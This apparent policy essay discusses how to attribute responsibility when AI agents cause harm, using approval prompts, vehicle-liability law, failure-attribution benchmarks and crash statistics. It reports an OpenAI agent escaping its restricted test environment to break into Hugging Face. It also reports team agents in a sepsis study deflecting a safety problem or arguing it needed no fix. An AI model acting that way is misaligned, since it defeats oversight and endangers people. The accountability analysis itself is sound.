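An approval prompt is the most common form of human control over agents. It is also the easiest to use to make a person a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. Carmakers have also been tempted to shift responsibility this way. Robohub's *Why Tesla's purported liability fix is technically and legally questionable* discusses the idea that a driver who initiates each automated lane change takes on responsibility for it. The article expresses doubt that this small action would keep drivers engaged enough to respond quickly when something unusual happens.

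An approval proves that a person acted, but not that they understood what they approved. *Meaningful human control*, a concept from the philosophy of technology, helps explain what is missing. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes its two conditions, which come from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. First, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who designed and deployed it and to the conditions around it. Second, its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design, deployment or operation. That person could be an engineer or a manager, so this requirement alone does not make the person who clicked "approve" responsible.

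A workable test is to count a person's approval in assigning responsibility only if they had the relevant information, enough time, the competence to judge and real power to refuse.

| Condition | What the control record should show | Who can usually ensure it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The exact request, what it would change and whether anyone could undo it | The agent builder |
| Time | When the request appeared, when the person answered, and how many requests came before it | The agent builder and the employer |
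| Competence | The person's role and training for this kind of decision | The employer |
| Power to refuse | That a refusal would have stopped the action, and what happened after earlier refusals | Both |

**Information** means that the person was told the consequences of the command as well as the command itself. If the database agent had only asked, "Run cleanup script?", the employee's approval would show very little about their responsibility. If the prompt had instead warned that the script would delete 4,000 records, and had listed ten pairs of customers with different names at the same address, the employee would have had enough information to spot the mistake.

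The time a person needs to review a request depends on the decision, so a fixed minimum of ten seconds would not work. A person can judge a request to rename one file almost immediately, but four seconds is too short to read a 300-line script before approving it.

**Competence** matters because people often use an agent for work they cannot do themselves. An employee who can't read code gains nothing from seeing the script on screen. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* makes a similar point about drivers, who must supervise opaque systems without strong training or clearly defined roles. JOLT Digest argues that a regulator that requires people to do a task they cannot reliably perform is effectively requiring them to breach their duty.

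**The power to refuse** is partly technical and partly social. Maria pressed "take over" but the job continued, so she did not have the power the button appeared to give her. Other people have a working button but would suffer for using it. JOLT Digest gives the example of social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare. They take the blame for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing the bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

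An approval that fails the test does not automatically make the agent's builder responsible. If the prompt was clear but the employer gave the job to an untrained temporary worker, the finding should name the employer's staffing decision. When an approval passes, the finding should name both the person and the agent. The employee who approved the deletion after a clear warning contributed to the loss, but so did the agent that wrote the faulty script.

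#### How much an ordinary approval proves

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, given earlier, make it possible to estimate how much reassurance a click provides. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 86.4% of paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and users approve 97% of the harmless ones:

- Harmless requests approved: 9,900 × 0.97 = 9,603
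- Dangerous requests approved: 100 × 0.864 ≈ 86
- Dangerous share of approved requests: 86 ÷ 9,689 ≈ 0.89%

The approvals reduce the share of dangerous commands from 1% to only 0.89%. Late in a long session, when the testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands, the share would be 0.98%. The 1% is invented, and the two approval rates come from different groups of people, but approvals would reduce any small share by a similar proportion.

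The experiment also shows a problem with the four conditions. The planted commands were plainly dangerous and the testers could refuse them, so many of the approvals might meet them. Attribution would then pass to the person in a situation where most people fail.

The best way to assign responsibility is to compare the person with others in the same position. A reviewer's carelessness is a useful finding if one reviewer in a hundred approves a bad command, but if 86 in a hundred approve it, the approval process is also a cause, and its designer could have discovered this by testing. NHTSA took a similar view of foreseeable misuse in its Autopilot investigation. A company could fairly argue that its own staff do better than paid testers, but it should have to produce figures to show it.

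This comparison departs from Widen and Koopman's standard for the computer driver, that of an attentive human. Holding the person supervising to that standard would treat ordinary complacency as individual fault, which they objected to in the two prosecutions. Holding a machine to the higher standard is reasonable because an engineer can correct its lapses for every user at once.

### The case for holding people responsible

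One drawback of rules that favour the human is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the consequences. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* discusses it among motorists near automated cars, who may drive less cautiously because they expect those cars to adapt. An employee who knows they will never be blamed for approving an agent's actions has a similar reason to stop reading the approval prompts.

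The Autopilot crashes suggest that holding people fully responsible is not enough to keep them attentive. Drivers were legally responsible for supervising throughout, and their own lives were at risk, yet many failed to react in time to hazards that had been visible for several seconds. But crash data leave out drivers who avoided crashing because fear of blame kept them alert. The evidence therefore shows that a company can't rely on responsibility as a safety measure, but not that responsibility has no effect.

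The same crashes are also a reason not to excuse these drivers completely, because a complete finding would name both Autopilot and the driver. Widen and Koopman's duty to intervene is meant for such cases. A driver who can see a stopped lorry ahead should not be able to wait for a takeover request and then rely on the safe harbour.

A presumption against the system can also blame the wrong party when a person makes an independent mistake. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a study of how people judge shared control, includes a scenario in which a main driver keeps a car in an empty lane and a second driver overrides the decision, killing a man in the other lane. If the main driver were software, the presumption would initially attribute the death to it, even though it had chosen correctly. Its maker would need a record of the planned path and the override to correct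 the finding. An agent needs the same kind of record for cases in which a person rejects its safe plan and types a destructive command instead.

Some critics doubt that automation needs special rules. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, uses an economic model to argue that several familiar negligence rules can handle automated vehicles, although the model focuses more on how the vehicles interact with other road users than on a person supervising from inside. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* warns that such rules create uncertainty for companies deploying these vehicles, and cites research by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that found Waymo's system far safer than a typical human driver. If automated driving prevents injuries, rules that delay it will leave more people injured.

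That objection is stronger against rules that impose new penalties than against attribution in an incident report, which need not decide who pays. Widen and Koopman also claim that their own proposal offers more certainty than existing law, under which a court could hold the user of a Level 3 car responsible for everything it does, even if the manufacturer has told the user that they may read a book.

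The UK Act protects people from blame for a machine's actions while keeping them responsible for their own choices. A person loses the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the vehicle so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions. A person who leaves the driving seat remains the user-in-charge until somebody else takes over or the feature disengages. A rule for agents could treat users the same way. If somebody knowingly disables a safety check, or starts an agent on a live system and goes home, the findings should include that decision, even if they never saw the command that did the damage.

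An employer could test whether lenient attribution makes people less careful. It could mix harmless imitations of dangerous commands into its staff's ordinary approval prompts, tell one group that they will be held responsible for what they approve and another that they won't, and compare how many of the imitations each group refuses.

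## Assigning responsibility among several agents and companies

Maria's case involved one person and one agent. In larger tasks, a *coordinator* agent divides the work among other agents, which may belong to different companies and may delegate some of their share. Each agent usually sees only its own instructions and whatever the others pass to it.

Suppose a telephone company asks its coordinator to disconnect unused landlines. One agent lists the lines with no outgoing calls for a year. A billing contractor's agent removes any line with an unpaid bill from the list. A third agent disconnects the 5,000 lines that remain. All three do exactly what the coordinator asked, and the coordinator's plan looks sensible, because a line with no outgoing calls is usually unused. But 40 of the lines serve emergency alarms in the homes of elderly people, who pay every month and have never had to press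 the button. A week later, one of these people falls, and the alarm cannot dial out.

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes a similar case in which no single trade breaches a limit but the portfolio gradually becomes too concentrated. A last-controller rule would attribute the landline incident to the third agent, which had received only a list of numbers.

### Finding the agent and the step

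Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the first widely used test of it, the Who&When benchmark, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer practical questions, and three experts labelled 184 failures. For each failure, the experts identified the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then asked language models to identify both from the log. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

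Any one of three corrections would have saved the alarm lines: a better plan from the coordinator, a better list, or a check before disconnection. The benchmark's definition counts only the earliest, which is the coordinator's plan. A regulator that used this definition for official reports would tend to blame whoever planned the work and overlook the missing final check, which may be the easiest thing to fix.

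Automated failure attribution has become more accurate since 2025. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model first map how each step used information from earlier ones, then choose the decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traced errors backwards from the wrong answer with a method called EMFA. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply showed the logs to newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

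A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains failures that researchers caused on purpose. They planted one error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the cause is known (*ReCast*, 2026).

| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods of 2025 | Who&When, all logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When, all logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
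| EMFA | Who&When, longer logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | Who&When, some of the longer logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, sample of planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small model that found the exact step for 90.9% of planted errors. The same method found the exact step in 27.1% of 218 natural failures from another benchmark, still better than the rival methods they tested. Part of the drop may come from having far fewer natural failures to train on.

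Many natural failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible, often by passing the customer to a human. Labels for these runs usually mark the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end, so always choosing the last step, without reading the run, matched 67% to 96% of the labels in their tests. On failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, this method did little better than chance.

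### Whether official reports can rely on automated attribution

Automated attribution is not accurate enough to serve as an official finding. DeFA identified the correct agent in 72.3% of cases, and RecordRoute identified the correct step in 27.1% of natural failures. When the agents belong to different companies, blaming the wrong agent might force an innocent company to defend itself. These studies did not test the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

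The methods are already useful for deciding where to look. DeFA came within three steps of the right answer in 71.7% of the Who&When logs, which could save an investigator much reading. Experts spent about 84 hours labelling those logs, or 27 minutes per failure. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures, so a regulator could use automated attribution to spot patterns across many reports.

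Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agreement among three independent annotators was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information, because a failure can have more than one valid explanation, as in the landline case.

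Investigators can get stronger evidence by restoring the system to a saved point, changing only the suspected cause and letting the agent continue. If the harm no longer occurs, they have evidence for that cause that the log alone could not provide. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes this test as a reporting standard.

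But the restored system has to behave like the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that it can fail to do so without anyone noticing. They saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random, then restarted each from identical copies. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position as well made all 24 match. A report that relies on a replay should therefore include how often an unaltered replay reproduced the original events.

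Replays are even harder when several companies ran parts of the task, since each would have to restore its own system. Some investigations will end without an answer, and the report form should allow for that. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. The system varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately where it can, and uses a "multi-cause or unknown" label when it cannot isolate the cause. A form without that option would push companies to guess, and the easiest guess would be the agent or company that acted last.

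### Why teams of agents miss problems

In the landline case, nobody checked the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams generally have this weakness. The study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

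The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did, so a company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap ranged from 3 to 17 points and was smallest for Mythos Preview.

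Another model then read the transcripts of every run. In the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Some agents wrote that the problem was another agent's responsibility, and others argued that it needed no fix. Across all five models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task. The researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so neither result proves that the behaviours caused the gap.

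The researchers also tried ways to close the gap. The table gives the average change in safety score, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 | +12 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both | +32 | +8.5 |

The manager made one of the coders the *safety lead*, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. Appointing a safety lead more than closed the average gap in the sepsis task, but in the news task its effect alone was too small to distinguish from zero. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not close the gap in the sepsis task, and neither did having the agents review one another's work.

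These results come from one developer's models and concern preventing harm, so they are only indirect evidence about how companies should report it. But reporting can fail in the same way. If each company reports only on its own part of the landline task, each can truthfully say that its agent worked correctly. One named party should therefore be accountable for the whole task.

*Answering* here means finding out what happened along the entire chain and explaining it to the regulator. It does not mean taking all the blame, and it does not change which companies must file when they learn of an incident. The answering party needs authority as well as a title, like the safety lead, who could edit any file, so its contracts should let it obtain the other companies' records and stop their agents.

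### When an outsider takes control

Control sometimes passes to someone no company in the chain chose. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance found that the attackers had spent months inside its systems. They reached the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets with the help of a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and the company's internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

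Journalists covering the same investigation into the Binance hack emphasized different causes. The headline *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) points to the interview. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blames staff for letting AI write code with little checking. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert stresses that the company's own AI tools became part of the attack. All three explanations could be right, but an incident report form that allows only one cause would leave out the other two.

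When an outsider takes control of an agent, the incident report should record this *compromise* as one of the causes, and the deploying organisation should still have a duty to report. Although the thieves chose to steal, Binance decided what its AI tools could reach. It responded by rebuilding systems and withdrawing credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Only Binance could take these steps, and other companies with similar tools could learn most from this response.

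An exemption for compromised agents would also be easy to abuse. A company could allege a hack after any embarrassing failure, and disproving it might take months. With no exemption, the company gains nothing by alleging a hack and has to report when the outsider gained control, what access the agent already had, which checks failed and when somebody noticed. A company that took every reasonable precaution can show that in the report.

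An apparent attack by an outsider can also turn out to be the actions of another company's agent. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, pursuing an assigned goal, escaped its restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. A victim must be able to report an attack without knowing who was responsible, and the regulator should keep the case open because the company that deployed the agent may not yet know about the harm or have come forward.

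### Which company should answer for the chain

Suppose the telephone company responds to the alarm failure by hiring a contractor to make the disconnections. The company's own agents now produce only lists, and the contractor's agent takes every risky step. The table compares three rules for attributing incidents under this arrangement.

| Incident | Originating organisation | Operator of the agent that acted | All parties in the chain |
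|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's agent disconnects alarm lines on the company's list | Company | Contractor | Both |
| The contractor's agent disconnects lines that were not on the list | Company | Contractor | Both |
| An outsider hijacks the contractor's agent | Company | Contractor | Both, and the outsider |

**Attribution to each agent's operator** fails the test in the first row because the findings leave out the company that chose the goal and supplied the faulty list. This is the last-controller rule applied to companies, and it would reward any business that moved its riskiest steps to another company. It works better in the second row, where the contractor made its own mistake and is best placed to correct it.

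**Attribution to the originating organisation** removes the reward for outsourcing, but in the second row it blames the company for an error that the contractor made alone. The rule should define the originator as the organisation that set the original goal and put the first agent to work on it. That definition would also cover a company that orders "lower network costs" and leaves the contractor to decide which lines to cut. If the originator were instead whoever gave the agent its latest instruction, a hijacker would count as the originator and the company would escape responsibility.

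**Attribution to all parties** omits nobody but gives little information about what each one did. In the second row, the company is named alongside the contractor even if the company's list was perfect. Naming everyone also leaves no one in particular responsible for investigating the whole chain.

In the best design, the originating organisation is always accountable for the task, but the findings name only the parties that contributed to the incident and state what each one did. In the first row, the findings would name the company for its list and perhaps the contractor for not asking what the lines were for. In the second, the company would have to explain the incident, but the findings would name only the contractor.

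For this to work, the rule has to cover each delegation:

- The duty to answer stays with the originating organisation, however many times others pass the work on.
- Every delegated task carries a task number and a code for the originator, which each company must pass on if it delegates further.
- The instructions state any known risks and whether the recipient may delegate.
- After an incident, each company gives the originator its control record for the task within a set time, such as five days. The originator reports any refusal.
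- If nobody can trace the originator, the earliest company that the regulator can identify answers until it shows who gave it the work.

The last rule could be hard on a small contractor whose customer has disappeared, but the contractor can protect itself by refusing tasks that arrive without a code. A small business at the start of a chain may lack the skill to investigate agents it rents, so the rule could let its supplier answer instead, if the supplier agrees in writing before the work begins. Larger companies should not have this option, since the telephone company would use it to pass the duty to the contractor that handles its disconnections.

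## Publishing and auditing the figures

Regulators usually publish the reports they collect, and readers count them to see which company is safest. NHTSA publishes its crash reports as a spreadsheet with one row per report. The agency cautions that the data "should not be assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes". Researchers who have analyzed the rows have found several ways a simple count misleads.

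### Why the federal crash data cannot rank companies

The largest gap is *exposure*, the amount of activity, such as miles driven, behind a count of incidents. NHTSA does not require companies to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. If one company has 50 crashes in a million miles and another has 100 in 50 million, the second company's crash rate is 25 times lower, but the spreadsheet shows it with twice as many crashes.

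Companies also learn of crashes in different ways, as the contrast between Tesla's and Ford's totals showed. They are not required to look for details missing from their first reports.

Duplicate reports distort the count further. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), began with 1,692 records of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. These records described 977 incidents, because some were updates and others came from a second company. General Motors filed its own report for every crash by its subsidiary Cruise, so counting rows would have at least doubled Cruise's total. The 2025 amendment, which usually accepts one report per crash, should reduce this problem in newer data.

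Companies have sometimes used different words for the same situation. When a car has nobody in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that a search for "None" in the 2021–2024 data returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Including crashes listed with a remote operator adds 120. The wider search may include cars that a person was steering from a distance, because the form does not distinguish steering a car from giving it advice. This ambiguity is a serious problem for studying handoffs, because the field is supposed to show who was driving.

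Other fields measure something different from what their names suggest. A tow-away does not necessarily mean the crash was severe, because fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. The type of automation can also be wrong, since companies have confused Level 2 systems with automated driving systems. NHTSA's charts leave out reports that list the type as unknown.

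The written narrative could resolve many of these doubts, but companies can ask NHTSA to withhold it, along with the software version and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the narratives had some text removed, and a few had all of it removed. Unredacted narratives also omit facts. In at least 46% of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the narrative did not mention the police, according to Jang.

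The narratives may also favour the company that wrote them. Jang used a language model to classify, from each narrative, which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded on the form showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording. A regulator that uses AI to summarise incident reports would have the same problem, so it should check the summaries against fields that the wording cannot influence.

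Consumer Reports argues that companies should rarely be able to treat the details of a crash on a public road as confidential, although it accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection. This distinction is sensible because a company can keep secret how its software decides when to give up control and still disclose that it did so, for example, four seconds before impact.

The spreadsheet also doesn't show who or what was driving immediately before impact, only that automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Teoh and colleagues had to work this out from the narratives, and they want the form to state it. They excluded 107 incidents in which a person was driving, but still counted the automation as in operation if a safety driver had taken over only to avoid an imminent crash. Otherwise, some of the system's worst driving would have been counted as human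 driving.

### How much a correction can change a crash rate

Publishing exposure lets readers calculate rates, but those rates aren't comparable if the systems were used in different conditions. Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates for its cars in 2018, with separate figures for driving with and without Autopilot. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined eleven quarters of these figures. On average, cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas using only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. After Goodall adjusted for the type of road, the difference was 10%.

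Drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, about 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of miles driven without it. A separate study of ordinary American drivers found about twice as many serious crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall used that ratio to estimate Tesla's crash rates with and without Autopilot as if 28% of the miles in each case had been on freeways, the same share as in that study.

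| Crashes per 100 million miles | With Autopilot | With active safety features only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla published them | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% lower |
| Adjusted for type of road | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% lower |

In two of the eleven quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it. The 10% figure is an estimate, because the method assumes that leaving the freeway doubles the risk for Autopilot too, which may be wrong, and the road data came from a small group of cars driven largely around Boston. Even so, most of the published advantage could have come from where people used Autopilot.

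Tesla owners also tended to be at the ages when drivers crash least. Adjusting for age raised the company's reported rates by about 11%. The adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with all cars, but not much when comparing Autopilot with other Tesla driving.

The definition of a crash can matter more than either adjustment. The national study recorded 27 crashes per 100 million miles in which an air bag deployed, 668 that were severe or worth reporting to the police, and 2,602 of any kind. A company that counted only air-bag crashes would look nearly 100 times safer than one that counted every crash. Goodall concluded that Tesla's rates could not be compared directly with those of the general public, because Tesla's threshold for counting a crash was unclear.

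Companies can also revise figures they have already published. In January 2023, Tesla changed its past reports, saying it had found events counted twice, events with no air bag or similar restraint deployed, and invalid mileage records. In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, Goodall (2024) found that Autopilot's quarterly crash rates changed by between −10.8% and +12.7%, and fell by 3.6% on average.

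The comparison group changed much more. Before the revision, Tesla split driving without Autopilot into two categories. In the first quarter of 2021, the rate was 48.8 with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The revised reports combined the two categories, with a rate of 101.6. Such a high average would mean that nearly all of those miles were driven with the features off, which is hard to believe because automatic emergency braking turns itself on at the start of every drive. The revised figures increase Autopilot's apparent advantage that quarter from 51% to 79%.

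Goodall considers several explanations, including missing data and an unusual definition of "active safety features", but cannot establish which is right. He discloses that he has done paid expert work for people suing Tesla. Readers can check his arithmetic against archived copies of the company's website, but only Tesla has the underlying crash and mileage data. An agent company that revises its figures should therefore have to leave the old ones online and publish the counts behind both versions.

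Regulators can make similar mistakes. In 2017, NHTSA announced that crashes in which air bags deployed had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the company installed Autosteer. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* concluded that the claim was not well founded, citing problems with the mileage data. Its authors had to sue the government to get the data.

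### What Waymo's figures add

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes causing injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes their report numbers so that researchers can repeat the calculation.

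These figures are much stronger evidence than Tesla's, but they still depend on estimates about human drivers. Many people never report their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which an air bag deployed, without adjusting for unreported crashes.

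Which human drivers Waymo is compared with matters more in some cities. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police was 68% lower than the human rate. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives that study's results by city, which differ from Waymo's own results.

| | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
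|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| All areas studied | 68% lower | 82% lower |

San Francisco has the smallest reduction in one analysis and the largest in the other. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, but the choice of comparison area probably explains much of the gap. In the IIHS analysis, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers across the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and denser areas generally have more crashes. Waymo's method seems fairer for judging its present service, but the IIHS method is simpler for an outsider to repeat. The IIHS result is also based on only 64 Waymo crashes.

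Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its human benchmark also excludes freeways. Many Waymo cars travel empty, so fewer people are at risk. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures somebody.

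Waymo's comparison also gives little information about handoffs, because it covers only miles with no human driver aboard. A good record on those miles does not show how safely Waymo's test cars return control to a safety driver. Agent companies could create a similar gap by publishing rates only for tasks that an agent finished alone, leaving out those in which a person took over.

### What agent companies should publish

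For agents, a useful public table would show who had control at several points before the harm. This invented example covers 500 incidents.

| Time before harm | Agent | Person | Nobody, with a process running | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of harm | 190 | 240 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 seconds | 265 | 165 | 40 | 30 |
| 5 minutes | 330 | 90 | 45 | 35 |
| 1 hour | 280 | 80 | 95 | 45 |

In the first row, people were in control in nearly half of the incidents, but five minutes earlier agents had control in two thirds of them. Neither row alone shows that agents cause more harm than people do, because agents may have had control for two thirds of all working time. The table needs a matching row for periods with no incident, which a company could produce by randomly sampling its control records.

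For each incident, a company should also publish the time from the last handoff to the harm and the time from the agent's relevant action to the harm. In the database case, both are about an hour, but they can differ greatly. If an agent grants an unnecessary permission on Monday, keeps working until Friday and hands over ten seconds before an intruder uses the permission, the two delays are ten seconds and four days. Publishing only the first would make the handoff look more important than the permission.

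Broad bands, such as "10 to 60 seconds" and "1 to 7 days", would be enough for the public, but the regulator needs the exact figures to check for gaming. Incidents with unknown control should have their own column, as in the example, because if a company could leave them out, poor record-keeping would improve its results.

### Choosing a measure of exposure

Agents have no equivalent of the mile. Each plausible unit has a weakness, and companies can exploit some of them.

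| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Roughly what the customer wanted | A task can be renaming a file or building a program, and the company decides where one ends |
| All actions | How much the agent did | Most may be harmless reads, and a vendor can split one edit into ten |
| Actions that change something | Opportunities to do damage | One command can change one record or 10,000 |
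| Running time | How long the agent was active | A faster agent looks worse for doing the same work in less time |
| Handoffs | Opportunities for a transfer to go wrong | Trivial approval prompts increase the number and lower the rate |

Another problem with measuring incidents per action is that a malfunction can lower the rate. When an agent's tools fail and it keeps retrying, as Copilot's agent does, the retries count as actions, so the same number of incidents is divided by a larger total.

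The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two vendors each have 30 incidents in a month.

| | Tasks | Actions | Incidents per 10,000 tasks | Incidents per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 100,000 | 600,000 | 3 | 50 |
| Vendor B | 60,000 | 1,200,000 | 5 | 25 |

Vendor A looks safer per task, but vendor B does per action. B's agent takes more actions per task, perhaps because it works in smaller steps or because customers give it longer jobs. If vendors had to publish only one rate, each could choose the unit that favours it. A rule should require at least the incident rates per task and per action that changes something, using definitions set by the regulator.

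Both figures also need a breakdown by setting. An agent that works mostly on test copies of a database is like a car driven mostly on freeways, and Goodall's correction shows how misleading an average across settings can be. Three categories might be enough to start with: actions on test systems, actions on live systems that a person can undo, and actions that nobody can undo. Going by Anthropic's estimate for its own interface, the last group would probably be very small, so a single average would hide it almost completely.

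Even good exposure figures won't support a ranking if one vendor hears about most of its failures and another hears about few of its own. A regulator should therefore not rank vendors whose typical delays between harm and notice differ widely.

### A statistical check for gaming

A company could try to keep its system out of the findings by timing handoffs to happen just before harm, or just early enough to fall outside a look-back window. The timing of handoffs across many incidents can show signs of either.

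The check begins with the number of handoffs that chance alone would produce. Suppose handoffs normally happen twice an hour. In the last ten seconds before 500 incidents, the expected number is:

500 × 2 × (10 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 2.8

If handoffs happened independently of one another and of the harm, eight or more handoffs would fall in those ten seconds less than 1% of the time. A regulator that found 60 in that period could rule out chance as the explanation.

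A large excess in the last few seconds would not be enough to infer manipulation, because alert users and sensible safety features would also produce one. An honest company with alert users might even have a larger excess than a dishonest one.

A jump in handoffs just outside the look-back window is harder to explain. If people are reacting to danger, handoffs should become steadily rarer the further back they are from the incident, and the danger shouldn't change at exactly 30 seconds. The table shows two invented patterns, in which only the last handoff before each incident is counted.

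| Time from last handoff to harm | Expected by chance | People reacting to danger | Possible gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 seconds | 2.8 | 60 | 25 |
| 10–20 seconds | 2.8 | 22 | 9 |
| 20–30 seconds | 2.8 | 9 | 3 |
| 30–40 seconds | 2.8 | 5 | 31 |
| 40–50 seconds | 2.8 | 3 | 4 |

A regulator can test the jump without knowing the usual rate of handoffs. In the last column, 34 handoffs fall in the two bands on either side of the 30-second limit, 31 of them in the outer band. If handoffs become rarer further back, the outer band should contain no more than about half, or 17. The probability of 31 or more would then be less than one in a million.

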